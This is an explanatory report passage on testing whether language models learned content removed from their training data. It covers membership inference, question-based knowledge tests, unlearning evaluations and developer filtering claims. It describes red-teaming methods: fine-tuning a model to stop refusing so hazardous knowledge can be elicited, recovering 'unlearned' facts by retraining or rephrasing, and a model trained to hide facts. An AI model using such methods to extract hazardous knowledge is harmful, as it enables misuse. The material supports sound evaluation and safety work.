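The study used 7,814 matched pairs of documents in a training stage of 50 billion tokens. The documents were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. Those in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally easy for the model to predict beforehand. The study chose which one to insert by coin flip, so differences in date or style can't explain the results.

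For each document d, they calculated the gain in average log-probability per token, ℓ, between the model trained with the inserted documents and its twin, the official model:

g(d) = ℓ_trained(d) − ℓ_twin(d)

The effect of membership in a pair is the inserted document's gain minus the gain of the document left out. In the main analysis, the model saw each inserted document once. The effect was positive in 85.4 percent of the 4,832 pairs, but its standard deviation (0.0309) was larger than its mean (0.0221).

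To ensure that the documents in this analysis were new to the model, the researchers searched its earlier training data for shared passages of at least 40 words. Shorter matches and paraphrases could remain, so the model may have already learned some of the content of the "unseen" documents.

The table shows how well a tester could identify individual documents with different reference models, using one threshold for all types of document.

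| Reference model | AUC | Used documents caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| A model trained on the official data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The published model from before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None, plain loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| None, best score tried | 0.566 | 1.6% |

An outsider could try to build the second kind of reference by following the published training recipe. The one used in the experiment was almost as good as the twin, but it used the official data mixture, which an outsider may not be able to reproduce. Without a reference, the tests were not much better than flagging documents at random.

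How far to trust a flag depends on how common used documents are among those tested. If a share π of the documents were in the training data, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If 0.2 percent of the documents were in the training data, as in the earlier example of 100,000 documents, the share of flags that are correct is (0.002 × 0.038) / (0.002 × 0.038 + 0.998 × 0.01), or about 0.8 percent. That share rises to 17 percent if 5 percent of the documents were in the training data, and to 79 percent if half were.

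When the test doesn't flag a document, the result gives almost no information about whether the developer used it in training. The test leaves 96.2 percent of used documents and 99 percent of unused ones unflagged. A tester who starts with a 50 percent estimate that the developer used the document should lower it only to 49.3 percent.

### Which documents are easier to detect?

Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its random noise raised the test's detection rate from 3.8 to 8.8 percent. With a separate threshold for each type of document as well, the average rate rose to 31.4 percent.

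Separate thresholds help because unused arXiv papers have unusually high scores, and a single threshold must be strict enough to avoid flagging them. With a separate threshold for each document type but no noise adjustment, the test caught 52 percent of Stack Exchange posts and only 5.5 percent of full arXiv papers. The average effect of training was similar for both, but the papers' scores varied much more.

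In papers with at least 4,096 tokens, the membership test's AUC rose from 0.587 using the first 16 tokens to 0.726 using the first 4,096, but scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. A long technical document, which may contain the most detailed hazardous information, can therefore be harder to identify as training data than a short post.

The final score also doesn't show how strongly the model responded to a document when it first trained on it. Documents inserted early had a peak effect of 0.0843, of which at most 21 percent remained at the end. Documents inserted near the end had a peak effect of only 0.0217 because the training settings made the model's updates smaller over time. They kept up to 82 percent of it. In both cases, the remaining effect was at most about 0.018, so a tester with only the finished model couldn't tell a large effect that had mostly faded from a small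 recent one.

Banaei and colleagues then used the official process to train both the model and its twin into assistants, and 89 percent of the average effect remained. But individual documents became harder to distinguish, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

### Repetition and a change of format

Repeated exposure makes detection much easier. The researchers inserted some arXiv papers between 2 and 32 times and compared each group with matched papers they had left out.

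| Times the model saw the paper | Average effect per token | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

For papers the model saw 32 times, the average effect reached 0.7258. The detection rates for repeated papers are less certain because each group had only about 100 pairs, so one or two unused papers determined the threshold. Even for papers the model saw eight times, only 13 percent of flags would be correct if 0.2 percent of the tested documents were in the training data.

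These copies were identical, but a hazardous fact on the web may appear once on each of eight differently worded pages. The model would then have eight chances to learn the fact without training on any one page eight times.

Even a change of format weakens the trace. When the model trained on the LaTeX version of a paper, the effect on the PDF version was about 0.35 times as large, although the two versions share the same content and most sentences. A paraphrase changes far more of the text, so training on one would probably leave an even weaker trace on the original.

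The comparison of formats also showed that a difference in format can mislead a tester. The researchers first compared inserted papers in LaTeX form with unused papers in PDF form. The twin had trained on neither group, but its scores still separated them with an AUC of 0.84 because of the format alone. When the researchers scored both groups in the same format, the twin's AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF, close to chance, as it should be.

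### When similar documents matter more than the document itself

Training on the inserted documents also made unseen documents more probable. For arXiv papers that the researchers had matched but left out, the average log-probability rose by 0.0421 per token compared with the twin. For inserted papers it rose by 0.0653, only 0.0232 more, so almost two-thirds of the average rise for an inserted paper would have occurred even if the researchers had left that paper out.

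The shift was much smaller for other kinds of text, at 0.0107 for unseen Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for Stack Exchange posts. About 90 percent of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, which may explain most of the difference. Ordinary variation between training runs can't explain it, because two official runs with the same data in different orders differed by only 0.0001 on average on unseen text.

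A tester who ignores this shift can wrongly accuse a developer of using a paper when the developer used only similar ones. The researchers therefore paired each paper with an unused one from the same field, which removes the shift on average.

The shift could come from the model learning the format and vocabulary of scientific papers, facts that many of them share, or both. The researchers did not ask the model any questions, so their results can't separate these explanations. If the model did learn shared facts, a matched comparison would subtract them along with everything else the two papers have in common, so it would be suitable for establishing membership but not knowledge.

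### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about individual documents can become strong evidence about a group. The average effect in the OLMo 2 study was 0.71 times its standard deviation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a tester needs approximately

((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

pairs, which rounds up to 13. The two numbers in the numerator come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. Banaei and colleagues checked the result by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their data, and the test succeeded in 81 percent of the draws.

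Comparing the average scores of unpaired groups also works well. With the twin as the reference, the AUC rises from 0.767 for one document to 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20. This is the best reply to the claim that membership tests don't work on large-scale training. The tests can provide convincing evidence that a developer used a collection, even when almost none of its documents can be identified individually.

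Thirteen pairs are enough only if the tester has a close reference model and well-matched documents. With only the published model from before the training stage, the tester needs 87 pairs. Poor matches are a more serious problem, because adding more documents doesn't average away a difference between fields. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time.

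A developer with a list of hazardous documents to remove could use a collection test to detect that a filter failed to run and left the whole list in the data. The test would be less useful if the filter missed only two of 200 documents, because the other 198 would dilute the effect. An outside tester would also need similar hazardous documents that the developer certainly did not use.

Even a perfect collection test could miss the velsite fact. If the data contained many other pages about velsite, they might raise the scores of the removed pages and the matched unused pages equally. The test would then correctly show no sign that the developer had used the removed collection, even though the model had learned the temperature.

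### Newer tests

Some recent tests use much more than a document's average loss. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) gave a model the beginning of a text and trained it with rewards to reproduce the ending. They hypothesized that this would be easier for texts from the model's training data. To limit how much the model learned from the rewards, they also rewarded it for matching endings from other texts.

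The researchers tested models on original texts and paraphrases. The table shows AUCs for plain loss and for ADRA+, the strongest version of their new method.

| Texts and model | Loss, originals | Loss, paraphrases | ADRA+, originals | ADRA+, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, Llama 2 7B | 0.606 | 0.572 | 0.784 | 0.745 |
| Wikipedia, Qwen2 7B | 0.457 | 0.474 | 0.606 | 0.566 |
| arXiv papers, Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.924 | 0.903 |

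ADRA+ did only slightly worse on paraphrases, which suggests that it depends less on exact wording than plain loss tests might. But these models had already finished pretraining, so the researchers reworded the texts they tested, not the training texts. A removed velsite page is the reverse case, because the model trained on paraphrases and the tester has the original. ADRA+ might work there too, but these results don't show that it does.

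The AUCs for books and arXiv papers may also be high partly because the unused texts were newer than the used ones. The Wikipedia test was designed to reduce this difference, and its AUCs were much lower. The method also has a practical drawback for hazardous documents, because the tester would have to train a copy of the model to reproduce the hazardous text.

In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize the changes that fine-tuning causes. They fine-tuned ten language models on three collections of text, which gave them many examples of texts that were and were not used for fine-tuning. At each token, the classifier compares the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning.

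On seven other models with the same basic design, the classifier had an average AUC of 0.908 and identified 37.5 percent of the texts used in training at a 1 percent false-positive rate. EZ-MIA, the strongest older test in the comparison, identified 23 percent. The classifier also worked on three models with quite different designs, so its success doesn't depend on features specific to one kind of model.

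The classifier's value for finding paraphrased knowledge is less clear. Ilić and colleagues labelled a text as used only if the model had trained on that text, so the classifier did not learn to treat a paraphrase as evidence of the same content. The classifier also needs a copy of the model from before training on the texts in question. A tester may have one for a fine-tuned model, but when a developer filters the data for a model trained from scratch, the only earlier version is untrained.

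## How can an outside tester check for the knowledge itself?

An outside tester can check whether a model has learned the velsite fact by asking it. This avoids the main weakness of membership tests, because it doesn't matter where the model learned the temperature. But a model can guess an answer it never learned or fail to give one it has learned, so the tester has to choose the questions carefully and compare the results with those of other models.

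### Turning a document into questions

The tester first breaks the document into separate facts. Suppose the removed document includes the facts that velsite turns blue at 412 degrees, that it scratches glass, and that a surveyor discovered it in a salt mine. A model might have learned only some of these, and perhaps only one matters for safety, so the tester should score each separately.

The next step is to write several closed-book questions about each fact.

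| Question | Why the tester includes it |
|---|---|
| At what temperature does velsite turn blue? | It asks for the fact directly. |
| A sample of velsite has just turned blue in a furnace. How hot is the furnace? | The model has to use the fact. |
| Which mineral turns blue at 412 degrees? | The model has to recall the fact in reverse. |
| À quelle température la velsite devient-elle bleue ? | The model may have learned the fact only from French pages. |

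The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Does velsite turn blue at 412 degrees?", is weaker evidence because some models tend to agree with whatever the user suggests. A tester who uses one should also ask about 300 degrees, to see whether the model says yes to that too.

Open-ended questions need a scoring rule. *NanoKnow* (2026), a project that relates what small language models know to their published training data, counts a response as correct if it contains an exact match for one of the accepted answers. This rule is easy to automate, but if the answer is 412 degrees, it would wrongly accept "well above 412 degrees" and wrongly reject "four hundred and twelve", so a tester should also read a sample of the responses.

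Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but a model can sometimes guess the answer from the options. If the options are 300, 350, 412 and 500, a model might pick 412 because it is the only number that isn't round. Options such as 387, 412, 436 and 461 remove that clue. Another approach is the completion test that O'Brien and colleagues used, in which the model never sees the options together. They left out 197 questions that don't work in this format, such as those with the option "Both A and C".

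### Removing questions that don't need the document

Some questions can be answered without the document, and the tester can find many of them by trying the questions on other models. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents remember and combine information from long texts, researchers gave 1,604 questions to three models without the texts. They told the models to abstain unless they were confident, then dropped the 190 questions that at least two models answered correctly. Without the option to abstain, three models guessing at random on four-option questions would give at least two correct answers about 16 percent of the time, and the tester would discard many good questions by accident.

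This method can backfire when the document is on the public web. The other models may have trained on it or its copies, so dropping the questions they answer correctly would leave the test without the facts that are easiest to learn. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by showing other models only the answer options. They included Llama 3.3 70B partly because its training data ended before the test questions became public, so it was unlikely to have memorized the answers.

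A model might also work out the velsite temperature from the textbook rule and the mineral's density. The tester can check for this by putting the question to a capable model that has general reference material but not the removed page. If that model finds the answer, the question measures reasoning as well as knowledge of the page. The tester should report such questions separately rather than discard them, because a hazardous answer is still hazardous when a model derives it.

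### Why a score needs a control

On n questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random gets n/4 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(n · ¼ · ¾)

Random guessing on 40 four-choice questions gives an average of 10 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. If the model gets 18 right, its score is almost three standard deviations above that average, and random guessing would do as well only about once in 200 attempts.

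The tester then gives the same questions to a control model, a similar model trained without the topic, and it gets 17 right. Those correct answers must come from clues in the options or general knowledge, so the first model's one extra correct answer is no evidence of additional knowledge. If the two models' answers were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 even if neither had any knowledge of velsite. A gap would have to be about nine questions out of 40 to reach two standard deviations, but a gap of 10 percentage points would be enough on a test of 200 questions.

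The tester can learn more by comparing the models question by question. For example, both models might get the same 14 questions right, while the tested model alone gets another four and the control alone gets another three. The 14 shared questions are probably easy, which leaves four correct answers to compare with three.

Asking one question in several wordings also provides less evidence than asking about the same number of separate facts. Suppose the 40 questions cover only ten facts, with four wordings of each, and a model that is guessing gives the same answer to all four. Its score then depends on ten guesses worth four points each, and the standard deviation doubles to 5.5. A score of 18 is then only about 1.5 standard deviations above chance.

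O'Brien and colleagues found that a model's score can rise without new knowledge. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then trained their filtered models on the altered papers. They expected this to lower the models' scores on the proxy questions, but it often raised them. The false papers should not have taught the models correct answers, so the researchers suspect that practice with the vocabulary and concepts of biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

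A tester also needs a control model that has knowledge of the subject, to confirm that the test can detect it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent and the filtered one 30.8 percent, with chance at 25 percent. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so even perfect filtering could hardly have lowered the score much. The filtered model's remaining 5.8 points could come from knowledge that the filter missed or from clues in the answer options. A tester can't distinguish these explanations without a model that certainly lacks knowledge of the subject.

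Developers can train matched pairs of models, as Chen and colleagues did, but outsiders usually can't afford to. For this area of biology, they can use the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. However, those models have 6.9 billion parameters, and a frontier model would probably be much better at guessing. *NanoKnow* compares questions instead of models. It compares a model's accuracy on questions whose answers appear in the pretraining data with its accuracy on questions whose answers don't. This requires access to the entire pretraining dataset, which is private for most commercial models.

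### Why a wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance

A model may have learned the temperature but refuse to give it, because developers train models to decline hazardous requests. The tester should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, they can check whether it assigns 412 a higher probability than the other options even when it refuses to answer. If they have the weights, they can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, to see what an attacker could get from them.

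A model can also fail a test because of the prompt, even when it has the knowledge. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with another question unless the prompt contains worked examples, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested their models with 16 example questions and answers. A reasoning model may need to write out its reasoning before it can recall a fact. In some unlearning experiments, researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten information just by changing the format of the question.

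Looking inside the model can also miss knowledge. Probing revealed useful information in Evo 2, the genome model whose direct predictions had suggested that it contained almost no knowledge of viruses. But Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, even though carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge. A probe reads the model's internal state for a particular input, so it can miss information in the weights that the input doesn't activate.

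Knowledge may also become detectable only after fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes, the average correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164. This took about 29 hours on one high-end chip. But the model could have learned something new from the genomes, so the improvement doesn't show how much knowledge it had before fine-tuning.

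### Retraining on some facts to reveal others

Deeb and Roger designed a five-step test to distinguish hidden knowledge from new learning. They developed it for unlearning, to check whether a method has removed facts the model once knew or only made them harder to access.

1. Collect facts that the model should no longer know, chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
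2. Split them at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V.
3. Fine-tune the model on T.
4. Ask it about V.
5. Do the same with a model that never learned either set.

Suppose the facts are the birth years of randomly named people. Learning that Aidan Li was born in 1965 provides no information about when Alla Nelles was born. If fine-tuning on Li's birth year makes the model correctly answer questions about Nelles, the second fact must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on some of the facts can reveal the rest because many unlearning methods train the model to suppress a subject in general, and training on some of the facts undoes that suppression for the others.

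Deeb and Roger also define complete removal mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer to a question and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the velsite example, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if the true temperature were 413. Accuracy on V gives an estimate of whether this condition holds. High accuracy means that the weights contain information about the answers, while accuracy near chance suggests, without proving, that they don't.

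They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, mainly with three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a reduced version of WMDP, the source of the biological proxy questions that O'Brien and colleagues used. In each experiment, they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on another 157. To measure how much came back, they calculated

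recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method when unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed. The 88 percent slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because the formula doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 80 percent, a model that only guessed would score about 25 percent and have a recovery rate of about 31 percent. An 88 percent recovery rate would mean a score of 70.4 percent, which is a recovery of about 83 percent after subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing from both scores.

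For the control in step 5, Deeb and Roger used a model that had never been trained on the invented birth years. After fine-tuning on T, its highest accuracy on V was 31.2 percent, a little above chance. Since this was the best of many runs with different settings, luck could explain much of the margin above chance. Facts from pretraining don't allow as clean a control, because the model has already learned them.

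Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years through fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, and the results differed from those for the other facts. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35 percent, close to that of a model that had never learned the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. Invented facts help keep a test free of contamination, but tests that add them only at the end of training may overstate how well a method removes knowledge acquired in pretraining.

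The facts in T and V also have to be independent. An early version of the birth-year dataset accidentally listed some names more than once, with different years. With that version, retraining recovered the information even when the model had been treated with the two methods that later seemed to remove it. After Deeb and Roger corrected the error, retraining no longer recovered the information from models treated with those two methods.

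### Applying the test to a filtered model

A tester could use the same procedure on a model whose developer filtered its pretraining data. They would collect independent facts about velsite, fine-tune the model on most of them, and ask about the rest. If the model answered much more accurately than a control given the same fine-tuning, it must have learned some of the remaining facts in pretraining. The density and the temperature would have to be in the same set, because a model that knows the textbook rule can calculate one from the other.

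This would show whether the model already had the knowledge before testing, which ordinary fine-tuning can leave unclear. If a tester fine-tunes a filtered model on general text about velsite and the model then answers "412 degrees", it may have learned the temperature from that text. The result is easier to interpret if the model still can't answer. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood extensive fine-tuning on text about the subject of the questions, which is good evidence that they had little hidden knowledge to recover.

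Deeb and Roger also tried to defeat their own test by making a model hide the birth years of particular people while still answering questions about others. Accuracy on the hidden facts fell to 35 percent, but retraining quickly raised it to 83 percent. The test could still fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the model's weights, because revealing one would not reveal the others. The test also requires access to fine-tuning, which many developers don't offer for their most capable models.

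The test is also unsuitable for skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where practice on some tasks improves performance on others. The steps of a hazardous procedure present the same problem, because a model that learns half of them may be able to infer some of the rest.

### Does difficulty of relearning measure ignorance?

A tester can also measure how much fine-tuning a model needs before it performs as well as an unfiltered one. If it needs very little, it probably kept some of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that this measure lacks a clear baseline, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a model without the knowledge should need. Some methods are also designed to slow down fine-tuning, whether or not they remove any knowledge.

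Glarou and Jaggi used filtering alone as the baseline for their method. They trained models on data without medical text, but regularly interrupted training to make the models worse at predicting such text. To match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

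A 20-fold increase in the training needed for relearning is valuable if the aim is to make misuse harder, but it doesn't mean the model had 20 times less knowledge. The filtered model had already trained without the medical text, so much of the increase probably came from resistance to learning. To find out what a model contains, a tester needs the test with separate sets of facts. Measuring relearning is the right test for a developer who wants to know how much training an attacker would need.

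### Membership tests that try to follow meaning

Some researchers have tried to make membership inference respond to meaning instead of wording. In principle, such a test could detect the velsite fact without asking the model about it. In *Semantic Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Models*, Mozaffari and Marathe (2024) aim to determine whether a model was trained on any text that expresses a particular concept. In their example, "John Doe has leukemia" and "John Doe is undergoing chemotherapy" express the same concept.

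Mozaffari and Marathe's method replaces random words in a text to make several similar versions. It then measures how much each replacement changes the text's meaning, as represented by its embedding, and the model's loss. A small neural network learns which combinations of changes are typical of training text. They trained this network on 6,000 Wikipedia passages from The Pile's training set and 6,000 from its test set.

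They then tested the method on Pythia-12B, taking the passages left out of its training data from either The Pile's test set or newer Wikipedia pages. They also changed one word in each training passage to see whether the method could still detect it. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training passages | Compared with unused passages from The Pile | Compared with newer pages |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.674 | 0.934 |
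| One word deleted | 0.625 | 0.927 |
| One word repeated | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| One word added | 0.542 | 0.894 |

On unchanged passages from The Pile, the method did better than plain loss, which had an AUC of 0.549. But repeating one word, which hardly affects a passage's meaning, removed most of the method's advantage over guessing. Mozaffari and Marathe report that larger changes sharply reduced the performance of every method they tried, and they leave paraphrases to future work. The much higher AUCs in the last column hardly fell after the same edits, which suggests that they came mostly from differences between old and new pages.

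The more basic problem is that the neural network learned to predict whether a passage itself was in the training set. Mozaffari and Marathe labelled a passage from the test set as unused even if the training set stated the same facts elsewhere. For a removed velsite page whose paraphrases remain, the correct answer under these labels is "unused", while the correct answer to a knowledge test is "412 degrees". The method uses meaning only as a clue to whether the document was included. To test for concepts, researchers would have to label each passage by whether its content appeared anywhere in the training data.

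Deeb and Roger likewise reject membership inference as a measure of unlearning, because it doesn't measure what matters for preventing misuse.

### Can a correct answer show that the developer used the document?

Suppose a developer promises that it removed the velsite page from the training data, and a tester then proves that the model knows the temperature. Removing the page failed to keep the knowledge out, but the developer may still have kept its promise, because the model could have learned the temperature elsewhere.

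An unusual detail can narrow down the source. If the removed page misprinted a temperature as 421 degrees, and every other known source gave 412, a model that answered "421 degrees" would probably have learned it from that page or a near-duplicate. The tester could not tell which from the answer alone, because other sites could have copied the misprint.

Outsiders often can't check the training data. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that AI companies are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they filter it (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the results.

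### How developers word their claims

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". This is a claim about a process, which records of what the filter removed and an independent check of the remaining pages would support. A correct answer to a hazardous question would show that the filtering was incomplete, but not that the claim was false.

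For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it describes them as an additional layer of defence and acknowledges that filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. It also cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss. Halving a dataset doesn't exclude it, and if the trend in Kandpal and colleagues' trivia study applied here, halving the number of supporting documents would lower accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

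A filter's accuracy in classifying documents doesn't establish what the model knows. Chen and colleagues compared filters on machine-written examples of harmful and harmless text. When they added the classifier that did best on those examples to their filtering process, the model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly. They suggest that real web pages may have differed too much from the examples.

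OpenAI fine-tuned the finished version of its larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might, and concluded that the model still did not reach the company's "High" level of biological or cyber capability. This test is more relevant to misuse than a description of the filter, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare the model with an unfiltered version.

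In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google describes its filtering as a way to "reduce the likelihood" that its models produce harmful content. This is a claim about behaviour, and the best way to test it would be to compare the outputs of filtered and unfiltered models. A low rate of harmful answers from the released assistant would not show that the filtering worked, because Google also trained the assistant to avoid such answers. A knowledge test would not be enough either, since a model can know something hazardous and rarely mention it.

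Beam's developer had a narrower aim for one part of its filtering. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it removed duplicates and near-duplicates "to mitigate memorization risks". Testing whether the model can recite training passages would help support this claim, ideally with a comparison model trained with the duplicates included. A model that can't recite those passages could still answer questions about everything in them.

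Evo 2's developers made one of the few claims that outsiders can check directly. They stated which group of viral genomes they had excluded and published the training dataset, so anyone can search it to confirm that those genomes are absent. The probe results from Wei and colleagues address the separate question of what the model learned from the remaining data.
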